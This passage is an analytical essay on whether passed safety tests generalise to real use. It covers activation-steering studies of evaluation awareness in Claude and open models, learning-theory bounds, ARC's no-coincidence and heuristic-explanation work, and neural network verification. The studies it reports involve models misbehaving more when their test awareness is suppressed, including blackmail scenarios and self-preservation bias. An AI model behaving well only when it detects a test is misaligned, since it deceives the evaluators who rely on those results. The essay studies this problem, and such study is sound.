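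Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined testing a car on a flat, dry road to learn exactly how its top speed depended on the gas pedal. This relationship is useful and holds under many interventions on the pedal, but a hill, a headwind or a dirty spark plug will disrupt it. The laws of thermodynamics hold through all of these changes. Generalisations that survive no interventions, like the one about the dimes, explain nothing. Among those that survive some, Woodward thinks the more invariant ones often give deeper explanations.

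Sometimes one generalisation clearly survives more changes than another. The van der Waals equation for gases holds wherever the simpler ideal gas law does, and also in some conditions where the ideal gas law fails. When two generalisations each survive changes that the other doesn't, there may be no overall ranking, and scientists in each field have their own view of which changes matter most.

Safety tests tend to cover a narrow range of favourable conditions. The claim "the model refuses harmful requests" describes how the model's response changes when a request goes from harmless to harmful. This pattern might hold for every topic a tester tries but fail when the request is in Welsh or the user is persistent. It would then still be lawlike to a degree, and a developer who knew its limits could rely on it within them. For safety, one of the most important changes in conditions is from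 testing to ordinary use.

### Weakening the representation of a test

Researchers can't study the change from testing to ordinary use just by sending more requests, because those requests are also tests. They have instead tried to change the model's internal representation of whether it is in a test, using a method called activation steering. Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can compare the activations for prompts that suggest a test with those for prompts that suggest ordinary use, then add or subtract the average difference while the model writes its answer.

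The best-known case is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness." According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read a series of emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned being in a test much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe responses was near zero in standard tests and reached 8% in one trial with a particular steering vector.

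An increase in misbehaviour from about zero to 8% is serious, since the original tests had given almost no sign of it. But if the model were safe only in tests, it would have misbehaved nearly every time once the representation was gone. In Woodward's terms, most, but not all, of the good behaviour survived this intervention.

Results for later Claude models are milder. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that inhibiting these representations modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but results on other evaluations changed little. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.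 Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

### What else the intervention changes

These experiments are informative only if steering affects behaviour solely through the representation of a test. That may not be so, because according to the Opus 4.6 card, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. A request for help with a scam looks suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal, so steering that makes the model less suspicious of tests may also make it less suspicious of criminals. In that case, the model would behave better with real customers, when it isn't steered, than it did under steering. Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be hard to test. One could check whether the same representations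 are active during real attempts at misuse.

Steering in the opposite direction is a useful control. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered two open models in both directions and measured how often each showed a bias towards its own preservation. For Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness of the test left the rate nearly unchanged, while increasing awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. So a representation of being in a test can improve this model's behaviour, but it seems to have had little influence in the ordinary version of the test. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the rate, from 33.2% to 22.4% and 27.0%, so the effect probably has little to do with awareness. This model's results also varied a lot.

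Random directions are another control. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a direction in each of six open models that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance; random directions did not. They then compared the strength of this signal on 1,000 prompts with how far the model's answers showed awareness of a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model, roughly what random directions gave. Steering towards "test" nevertheless made three models talk more about tests. Strong steering could also damage a model's output, and a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, sometimes returned nothing. If a model misbehaves more under strong steering, this damage may account for some of the increase.

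According to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), a direction that detects a concept very well may push behaviour the opposite way when researchers add it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* argues that controlling a model through its activations doesn't imply that a prompt could have the same effect. An 8% rate under steering may therefore come from an internal state that no customer's message would produce.

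Steering can also change too little. Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often, but mostly had little impact on its unspoken awareness of being tested. When behaviour stays the same under steering, this may be because the model still represents the situation as a test.

Steering can be tested on a model already known to behave differently during evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards "deployment" made it add type hints less often, so the method can reveal conditional behaviour where it exists. The paper also cites a 2025 study of ordinary models by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which the effect of steering on safety-relevant behaviour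 differed between models in both size and direction.

Some evaluators try to make the tests more realistic instead of altering the model's activations. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, collects records of models at work in real deployments and checks whether a model can tell these records from evaluations. It also counts how often models mention unprompted that they might be in a test. According to the study, such remarks don't always invalidate a result. If customers send tasks as odd as the one that made a model suspicious in a test, the model will probably be suspicious of those too, and the test will still represent its behaviour in use.

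## The view that a genuine property has a short statement and an explanation

Steering a model or making its tests more realistic takes new experiments. Learning theory, the mathematics of how far conclusions from a sample carry over to new cases, can separate the English claim from the appendix claim using only the original 10,000 results. It measures how much freedom the claimant had to fit the condition to the results, which is far greater with a 600-entry appendix than with a single word. People who hold this view usually also want an explanation, because a short claim can be true by luck, or true only because of what its words mean.

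### What a condition costs

Start with a condition that the developer fixed before the test. Suppose the model fails on more than a fraction ε of the requests that meet it. Then each test passes with a probability below 1 − ε, and n independent tests all pass with a probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). (The 459 points needed to check one of Marzari and colleagues' boxes come from the same reasoning.)

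A developer who chooses the condition afterwards, from 2^k candidates, gives every bad candidate its own chance of a clean record. The chance that at least one bad candidate gets through is at most 2^k · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to d, the risk of error we are willing to run, and solving for ε gives

ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n.

With confidence 1 − d, the true failure rate inside the chosen condition is at most ε. Learning theorists call this an Occam bound, after William of Ockham, who is associated with the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Here k is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to pick one condition out of the candidates.

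In the example, n is 9,400. If d is 0.05, ln(1/d) is about 3. If "in English" is one of 1,024 simple conditions that could have been listed in advance, k is 10 and the bound is (6.9 + 3)/9,400, or about 0.1%. There are about 2^3,270 ways to pick 600 requests out of 10,000, so the appendix takes about 3,270 bits to specify. Its bound is (2,267 + 3)/9,400, or about 24%, which is worse than the 6% from counting the failures and ignoring the appendix.

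The appendix can count as a candidate even though the developer didn't know the requests beforehand. For any 600 positions in the test fixed in advance, the requests that turn up there form a list, and the other 9,400 are independent tests of the claim that excludes that list. Shorter lists also give poor bounds. With only 12 failures, the appendix would take about 131 bits and give a bound of about 0.9%, although the model would have failed just 0.12% of the tests.

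The bound covers only new requests from the same source as the tests. If a team of contractors wrote all 10,000, the 0.1% applies to further English requests from those contractors, not to requests from customers. The bound is also valid only if the developer kept the test requests out of training. Otherwise, training has fitted the model to the tests, and counting the possible conditions does not account for that.

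### Which language to count in

The invented word "plain" is not a good objection to the bound, because the developer must fix the language before seeing the results. Any language has at most 1,024 ten-bit names, and there are about 2^3,270 possible lists, so the chance that the list the developer turns out to need already has a short name is negligible. If the developer invents a name afterwards, it must be counted as being as long as its definition.

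"Grue" is harder to dismiss, because a community could have used it for centuries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), where he argues that learnability theory has made real progress on induction. He agrees with Goodman that simplicity depends on language, but a grue speaker can still say "green" in perhaps ten times as many words. Complexity theorists care about how the length of a hypothesis grows as the learning problem gets larger, and switching to an equally powerful vocabulary barely affects that growth. For our developer, making the English condition ten times as long would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.8%, still far below 24%.

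Aaronson doesn't claim that this solves the riddle. He thinks no analysis of language will settle why "green" fits the world better than "grue", because that is a question about the world. The bound doesn't favour "green". "All responses are test-safe" is only slightly longer than "all responses are safe", so 10,000 passes give the two claims nearly the same guarantee. Both guarantees are correct, since they cover only further tests. The claims differ over customers' requests, which the bound doesn't cover. Learning theory seems to me to turn Goodman's puzzle into the question of whether new cases come from the same source as the tests.

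Another problem arises if the language used to state conditions can mention the model. "Inputs on which the model is safe" is a short condition that anyone could have written before the test. The model never fails on inputs that meet it, so the true failure rate is zero, and the bound is about 0.1%. But nobody can tell whether a new request meets the condition without running the model and judging the answer, so the claim is useless to someone deciding whether to send the request. One solution is to allow only conditions that pass Lange's test.

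A deeper complaint is that no network could violate the claim, so we learn nothing about this network from knowing that the claim is true. If a claim is true of a particular network but false of nearly all the alternatives, we can reasonably ask why.

### Coincidences with reasons

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why his colleagues feel sure of statements that nobody has proved. They believe, for instance, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If the digit 3 made up 11%, they would expect somebody to find a reason, even if it was not a proof. Gowers's no-coincidence principle holds that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a real example, which is that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than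 those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand informally why, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The centre, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, wanted a version of this view precise enough to be true or false. It chose reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. For a circuit that acts on strings of 3n bits, P is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. P has the form of a safety claim, with "the input ends in n zeros" as the condition and "the output does not" as the requirement.

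Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles strings at random, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about 1,024 violations. The chance of none at all is roughly

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits have P all the same. One that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and nobody would call that luck.

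The conjecture is that a single checking program, the verifier, can recognise such reasons in general. It receives a circuit and a string of advice, which is supposed to point out whatever structure makes P true. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length must make the verifier accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice may do so.

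An earlier version used circuits that output 1 on every input. The centre dropped it partly because a verifier could ignore the advice and succeed by trying a few random inputs. Sampling would not work for P, because a circuit can violate P on so few inputs that sampling would never find one.

The 99% clause lets the verifier accept some circuits that don't have P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. By the same sort of estimate, it has P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and because it may have no way to tell them from the rest, it will also accept some that don't. If it had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever no input breaks a rule, a short certificate proves it. Most complexity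 theorists and the centre's researchers think this is false.

The conjecture appears to be still open in December 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans towards thinking it false, but points out that a refutation would show NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, so nobody should expect one soon. A proof may not come either, because researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspect that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. They have looked at small circuits with property P and found that the structure was obvious, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence about large ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

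### How much luck a choice can buy

Many unlikely things happen for no reason, so the principle needs a threshold. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the centre, suggests one based on the number of bits needed to specify a possibility. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that ought to come true 1% of the time, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and about ten will come true by chance. In general, n bits of selection in a statement can account for a coincidence with a probability of about 2^(−n), and anything much less likely needs a reason.

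On this view, the developer's claim about English is genuine and its claim about the appendix is not. A model that failed on a random 6% of requests would pass 9,400 requests named in advance with a probability of 0.94^9,400, or about 2^(−839). Selecting the requests in the appendix took 3,270 bits, far more than the 839 needed to produce a clean record by coincidence, so that record needs no further explanation. Specifying "in English" took only 10 bits, which is far too few. Something about the model must therefore explain its record in English, perhaps that the developer trained it to refuse using mostly English examples.

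We can know that a pattern has a reason without knowing whether it will continue. Hilton gives a hypothetical example about π. If 3s made up 11% of the first million digits, by induction we would expect the same of the digits after them. The no-coincidence principle implies only that there is a reason, which may or may not apply to later digits. Similarly, if a model passes all 10,000 tests, luck isn't a plausible explanation, but the reason could be that it refuses harmful requests or that it recognises tests, and the results alone don't show which.

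### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score for candidate explanations. The score is the surprise in the explanation (the number of bits of unexplained fact it relies on) plus the surprise that remains once we have the explanation. A lower score is better.

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Both the top and bottom halves of the circuit take all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look randomly chosen, but the output is TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

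1. Without any explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing that it is OR and not AND costs 1 bit. Each output now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise, and the total falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.
3. Each of the 15 connections in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the 8 pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate. In the other 7 pairs, both have one or neither does. This pattern costs 15 bits. It makes the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −1 at the inputs that halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. An OR gate is then TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits, which is hardly an improvement.
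4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the reverse. These 7 pairs cost 7 bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, they ensure that the bottom half always computes the exact opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The third step shows that a fact can look worthless until someone combines it with another. It also assumes that the AND and OR gates are random, which the fourth step corrects. Only the last explanation is a proof. The circuit's designer had chosen the top half at random and attached a negated copy, so there was probably nothing more to find.

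We can do the same calculation for the 10,000 requests. Someone who knows only that the model fails 6% of the time needs about 3,270 more bits of information to identify which requests failed. The appendix identifies them all but takes about 3,270 bits to state, so it explains nothing. "It fails when the request isn't in English" also identifies them all, and takes only about 10 bits.

The Alignment Research Center applies the same standard to a network that has memorised facts. If no explanation has a lower total than a lookup table, the lookup table is good enough. By this standard, an appendix could be the best available account of a model whose failures really are scattered, but it would still give no reason to expect the next request to be safe.

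### Short proofs and long ones

Goodman held that we accept a lawlike statement before checking all its instances, whereas we have to check an accidental truth, like the one about third sons, case by case. When a network has few enough inputs, someone can prove a claim about it by checking every input. Such a proof is valid but doesn't explain why the claim is true.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use a network's structure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small single-layer transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. By studying the networks' parameters, the researchers found that each network puts about 3.4 times as much weight on a number as on the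 number one below it, and then copies the number with the most weight.

They turned this account into 102 proof strategies. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
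| Use most of what is known about the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick based on which parts barely vary | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof works because, in networks of this form, correct answers on certain simpler sequences guarantee a correct answer on the full one. It is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. To shorten it further, the researchers had to replace parts of the network with simple approximations. Each approximation introduces a small error, and the proof must allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. One shortcut reduced the guaranteed accuracy to about 0.0003%, although the network was almost always right.

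Proofs of similar length also gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the simple description more closely. Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that the guarantee measures how faithful an explanation is to the network. Work on networks that learn group operations, a generalisation of addition, supports this interpretation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned two explanations of such networks into proofs. One proof gave worthless bounds, while the other gave useful bounds for most of the trained models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises exhaustive checking directly. An earlier study had described part of a network by going through all its inputs, which only reproduced that part's input-output table, with no compression and little insight.

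People wrote these proofs by hand for each task, which doesn't scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activations at many layers into one shared set of features. The experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. The method gave no useful guarantee for the whole model, only for single layers of one type. Its errors come from features that interact. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied only 30% of the total signal. A training penalty raised that share to 80% but made the crosscoder's reconstruction about 20% worse. This is progress on one source of error, but a proof about a chatbot's refusals is still distant.

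The Alignment Research Center concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof must rule out every way the parts could combine to produce an error, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody can prove that the digits of π are evenly spread, but treating them as random gives a sensible estimate that each digit appears one tenth of the time. The center therefore assumes there is no structure until somebody points some out, and then revises the estimate. It calls this a heuristic explanation. For the networks that pick the largest number, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Unlike a proof, however, an estimate comes with no guarantee and can be badly wrong if everyone has missed something.

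### Failures too rare to observe

Estimates of this kind would be most valuable for failures that testing will never find. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three things happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* observes that if we know the model's structure well enough to see that the three are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 10^(−18). Estimating the separate probabilities takes about three million runs, while waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18.

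The centre wants estimates that never assume that untried inputs resemble tried ones. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 tried inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A "mechanistic" estimate is 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, because it counts the 100 known cases and adds nothing for the rest until someone gives a reason to. By this standard, passing 10,000 tests is no evidence that a chatbot will handle request 10,001 safely. The standard is severe, but it is right if the model might recognise tests.

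Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used this approach to beat sampling on networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts with a mathematical summary of the possible inputs, including averages, variances and higher-order statistics, and calculates how each layer changes that summary, without ever running the network. They tested it on rare outputs of networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. With the same amount of computation, the new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, around two in a million. It outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,700.

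Deployed networks, however, are trained, not random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that training creates particular high-order patterns that the method would drop, and suggests that advice about the network's structure might identify which ones to keep. The group has not yet made this work.

For trained language models, the practical methods still depend on samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared searching for inputs that trigger a rare output with extrapolating from the model's internal scores. Both beat plain sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities from 10^(−5) down to 10^(−9) in models with one, two and four layers. For the rarest outputs,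 the search often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. A method that treated parts of the activations as independent avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. Assuming independence by default is therefore risky, because trained networks contain structure that the assumption misses.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to match the original. It can estimate a harmful-output probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimate is useful to a developer, but it doesn't explain why the probability has that value.

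### Surprising compared with what

Every figure in surprise accounting depends on a reference class, the set of alternatives used to judge how surprising a property is. The worked example assigns 1 bit to the final OR gate because its reference class contains only AND and OR. If the class had included all 16 possible two-input gates, each of the eight facts about gates would have contributed 4 bits, and the total would have been 47 bits instead of 23. Hilton has acknowledged that the choice of class was somewhat arbitrary and that the general problem remains unresolved.

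This hardly matters for the circuit, since 47 is still far below 256, but it matters more for trained networks. A chatbot that refuses 10,000 harmful requests is very surprising compared with networks that have random weights, but unsurprising compared with chatbots that a developer has trained until they pass such tests. The centre's answer is to keep track of this selection. If the total surprise of an explanation matches the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to look for a better explanation. This seems right in principle, but nobody knows how to do this calculation for a large model.

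Another objection is that many truths have no short reason. Critics of the conjecture cite Stephen Wolfram, who argues that for many simple programs there is no quicker way to learn what they do than to run them. If somebody picks a program at random and it halts after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation. Hilton's threshold deals with this case, because some programs are bound to halt after 100 steps and finding one shouldn't be surprising. The critics answer that any system for expressing reasons, however informal, will miss some truths, as Gödel showed for formal proof, and that some of these truths will look like outrageous coincidences. The centre's researchers reply that a reason needn't be a proof, and that such coincidences should be extremely rare. I find this reply plausible for circuits drawn at random, but less reassuring for a network that somebody has built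 to hide its reasons.

Alignment Research Center researchers take seriously the possibility that a network's behaviour has a short explanation that is impossible to find in its weights. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. If training could scramble a network in this way, it could hide the explanation. The centre therefore hopes to record the structure as training adds it. Its researchers conjecture that building the explanation alongside the network should take no more than about the same order of computing time as training. That might double the total computing time, which they consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

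## The view that a claim is worth exactly the region over which it is proved

Strict verifiers hold that a safety claim is worth as much as the region its proof covers. They do not mind whether that region is natural or simple, or whether somebody fitted it to the results. They also do not need the proof to explain why the claim holds. A proof that checks every input to a small network may explain nothing, but it leaves no input on which the claim could fail.

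### What a proof leaves open

Goodman's riddle arises because 10,000 passed tests fit "all responses are safe" and "all responses are test-safe" equally well. A proof that the network responds safely to every input in a region also covers the untested inputs in that region. If the region includes both requests that look like tests and requests that look real, the network can't be behaving well only on the tests. The proof doesn't use induction, so it doesn't matter which predicates are suitable for induction.

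Verifiers also have a direct answer to gerrymandering. The claim about thousands of small boxes around pictures that the network got right is true, but anyone who reads its condition can work out how little it covers. If no picture in real use ever lands in a box, the claim is worth nothing to the user, and no theory of natural properties is needed to see why. The only remaining question is whether the region contains the inputs that matter.

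### Deciding a claim by hand

Verifiers work best on networks built from ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero if it isn't ("off"). Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check over a region with flat sides. A verifier therefore splits a claim into cases by which neurons are on.

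Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to work through on paper. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two layers of two neurons:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b)  d = max(0, 0.1b − 0.5a)

The score for class 1 is c − d and the score for class 2 is d − c, so the network picks class 1 when c > d. Take the claim that it picks class 1 whenever x₁ > x₂. Under this condition a is always on, leaving two cases for b.

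1. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then b is off. So c = 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and d = 0. The network picks class 1, and three lines of algebra have covered infinitely many inputs.
2. If x₁ + x₂ > 0, then b is on. Now c is positive only if b < 2.5a, and d is positive only if b > 5a. The input (4, 3) gives a = 1 and b = 7, so c = 0 and d = 0.2, and the network picks class 2.

The claim is false, and (4, 3) is a counterexample. Adding "x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0" to the condition makes the claim true but leaves out inputs such as (1, 0) that the network also puts in class 1. The full preimage of class 1 is the region where x₁ > x₂ and 7x₂ < 3x₁.

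A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of on and off, so real verifiers avoid listing them. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, branch and bound. The verifier replaces each uncertain neuron with simple linear limits and calculates a pessimistic estimate of the margin by which the network meets the requirement. A positive estimate proves the whole case. If the estimate is negative, the verifier picks one neuron, splits the case into "on" and "off", and tries again. Ren and colleagues noticed that the estimate nearly always rises with each split, so their program makes several splits at once and searches for the point where the estimate turns positive. On 500 problems involving small image classifiers, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%, which is useful but not enough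 to make verifying a chatbot feasible.

### The aircraft networks

The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration explored a version made of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. The networks take measurements such as the distance, direction and speed of an intruding aircraft, and choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for the original benchmark.

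One region that Gopinath and colleagues checked requires the advice "clear of conflict" when all of these hold:

- the intruder is between 36,000 and 60,760 feet away;
- its direction from the drone is between 0.7 and 3.14 radians;
- its heading is between −3.14 and −3.13 radians;
- the drone's speed is between 900 and 1200;
- the intruder's speed is between 600 and 1200.

Proving this directly took about 31 minutes. A two-step proof took seven minutes. The first step showed that every input in the region produces a certain on/off pattern in the fifth layer, and the second showed that this pattern always leads to "clear of conflict". For a wider region, the direct proof had not finished after 12 hours.

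The region is broad in distance and speed but includes only about one in 628 of the possible headings. The proof does not cover an intruder whose heading is −3.12. The exact figures also matter because a proof covers the region entered into the verifier, which may differ from the one in the published description. The current version of *Property Inference* includes an erratum correcting the definitions of the three regions it checked.

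### Boxes around known pictures

No engineer can write intervals like these for a handwritten digit. Most verification of image classifiers therefore concerns local robustness, as in the claim about pictures close to a known 7. The condition is a small box around a known picture, in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, and the requirement is that the label stays the same. A developer can repeat this for every training picture, which makes the condition a union of small boxes. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that people settle for this because there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use.

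The boxes miss nearly everything else. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that any two pictures of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, were much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the field's 2021 competition. The distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any single pixel. Two people who write a 1 will put the stroke in slightly different places, so some pixel will be dark in one picture and light in the other, which makes the distance large.

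Larger boxes soon include adversarial examples. The network gave three different wrong labels to pictures within 0.2 of one training picture of a 1. A later paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports that boxes with an ε of 0.2 contained none of the MNIST test pictures.

By the verifier's own standard, then, such proofs are worth almost nothing as claims about new pictures. They are still useful against an attacker who starts from a known picture and may change it only slightly. A user could request a proof for the region around each new picture, which would show whether a small alteration could have changed the label, but not whether the label is right.

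### Regions drawn inside the network

Geng and colleagues proposed defining the region by which neurons an input turns on and off. Two pictures of a 1 may differ greatly in their pixels and still turn many of the same neurons on and off. To find a pattern for a digit, they pass all the training pictures of that digit through the network. A neuron goes into the pattern as "on" if it is on for at least a fraction δ of the pictures, and as "off" if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them. The other neurons can be either on or off. An input is in the region if it matches the whole pattern.

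Lowering δ lets more neurons into the pattern, which makes it harder to match. For the digit 1, the trade-off on test pictures was:

| δ | Pictures of a 1 that match (of 1,135) | Pictures of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ at 0.99, a verifier proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every input that matches the pattern. The region contains 84% of the test pictures of a 1, compared with 0% for the boxes. The paper's abstract gives the 84% as a figure for MNIST, but it applies only to the digit 1. For the other digits, the share is between 71% and 82%.

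These patterns include neurons that the proof doesn't need. The 2024 paper removes neurons one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still complete the proof. For the digit 0, this took 751 calls to the verifier, reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480, and raised the share of test pictures it covered from 72% to 99%.

Coverage is lower for the aircraft. In one type of head-on encounter, Geng and colleagues measured how much of the region where the network advises a weak left turn their proofs covered. Boxes around three reference points covered 4%. A pattern shared by the three points covered 11%, and the best pattern, learned from the whole region and then trimmed, covered 32%.

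High coverage can also mislead. The condition "the network labels this picture as a 1" would cover nearly every test picture of a 1, but the claim with that condition is trivially true. Checking a pattern that involves neurons in every layer means running almost the whole network, so the pattern may just restate the network's answer. It adds something only if it excludes inputs that the network gets wrong, and there is some evidence that patterns do this. Geng and colleagues could estimate patterns for VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, but could not prove anything about them. They made 100 adversarial versions of each selected picture, and the patterns excluded every one. On average, though, each pattern covered only about 40% of its class's training pictures.

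### Claims about every input

Another approach is to make a claim about the whole input space, so that the developer has no region to gerrymander. Boetius and Leue (2023) study such claims, which they call global specifications, in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. Because there is no known picture to supply the right answer, a global claim usually compares the network's outputs on two or more inputs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a certain output not go down when one input feature goes up and the others stay the same.

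If a network must give the same label to any two inputs within a small distance of each other, it must give every input the same label. This is because we can get from any input to any other in small steps, and the label cannot change at any step. Boetius and Leue therefore use weaker requirements. One lets the scores change by a small amount, and another lets the network output "not robust here" near the boundary between two labels.

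Verifying such a claim means joining two or more copies of the network into one larger network and searching all combinations of inputs. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2026), in *SMiLE*, avoid much of this computation by building the network differently. They train two simple models alongside a complicated one and clip the complicated model's internal values to stay between the simple models' outputs. The proof then needs to consider only the simple parts. They obtained guarantees of monotonicity, robustness and a kind of fairness, with accuracy close to that of methods made for a single property. However, the proof may also rule out behaviour that the full network would never have shown, so training restricts the network more than necessary.

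A claim that covers all inputs can still guarantee very little if its requirement is weak. A network that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust, and it never violates monotonicity or treats similar people differently. Boetius and Leue point out that one of their own examples, which requires the same decision for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, is easy to satisfy by withholding the attribute from the network. They add that this is known to be insufficient for fairness in practice. Global claims thus prevent a developer from choosing an input condition that leaves out the failures, but someone still has to check that the requirement is strong enough.

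### Conditions that software finds

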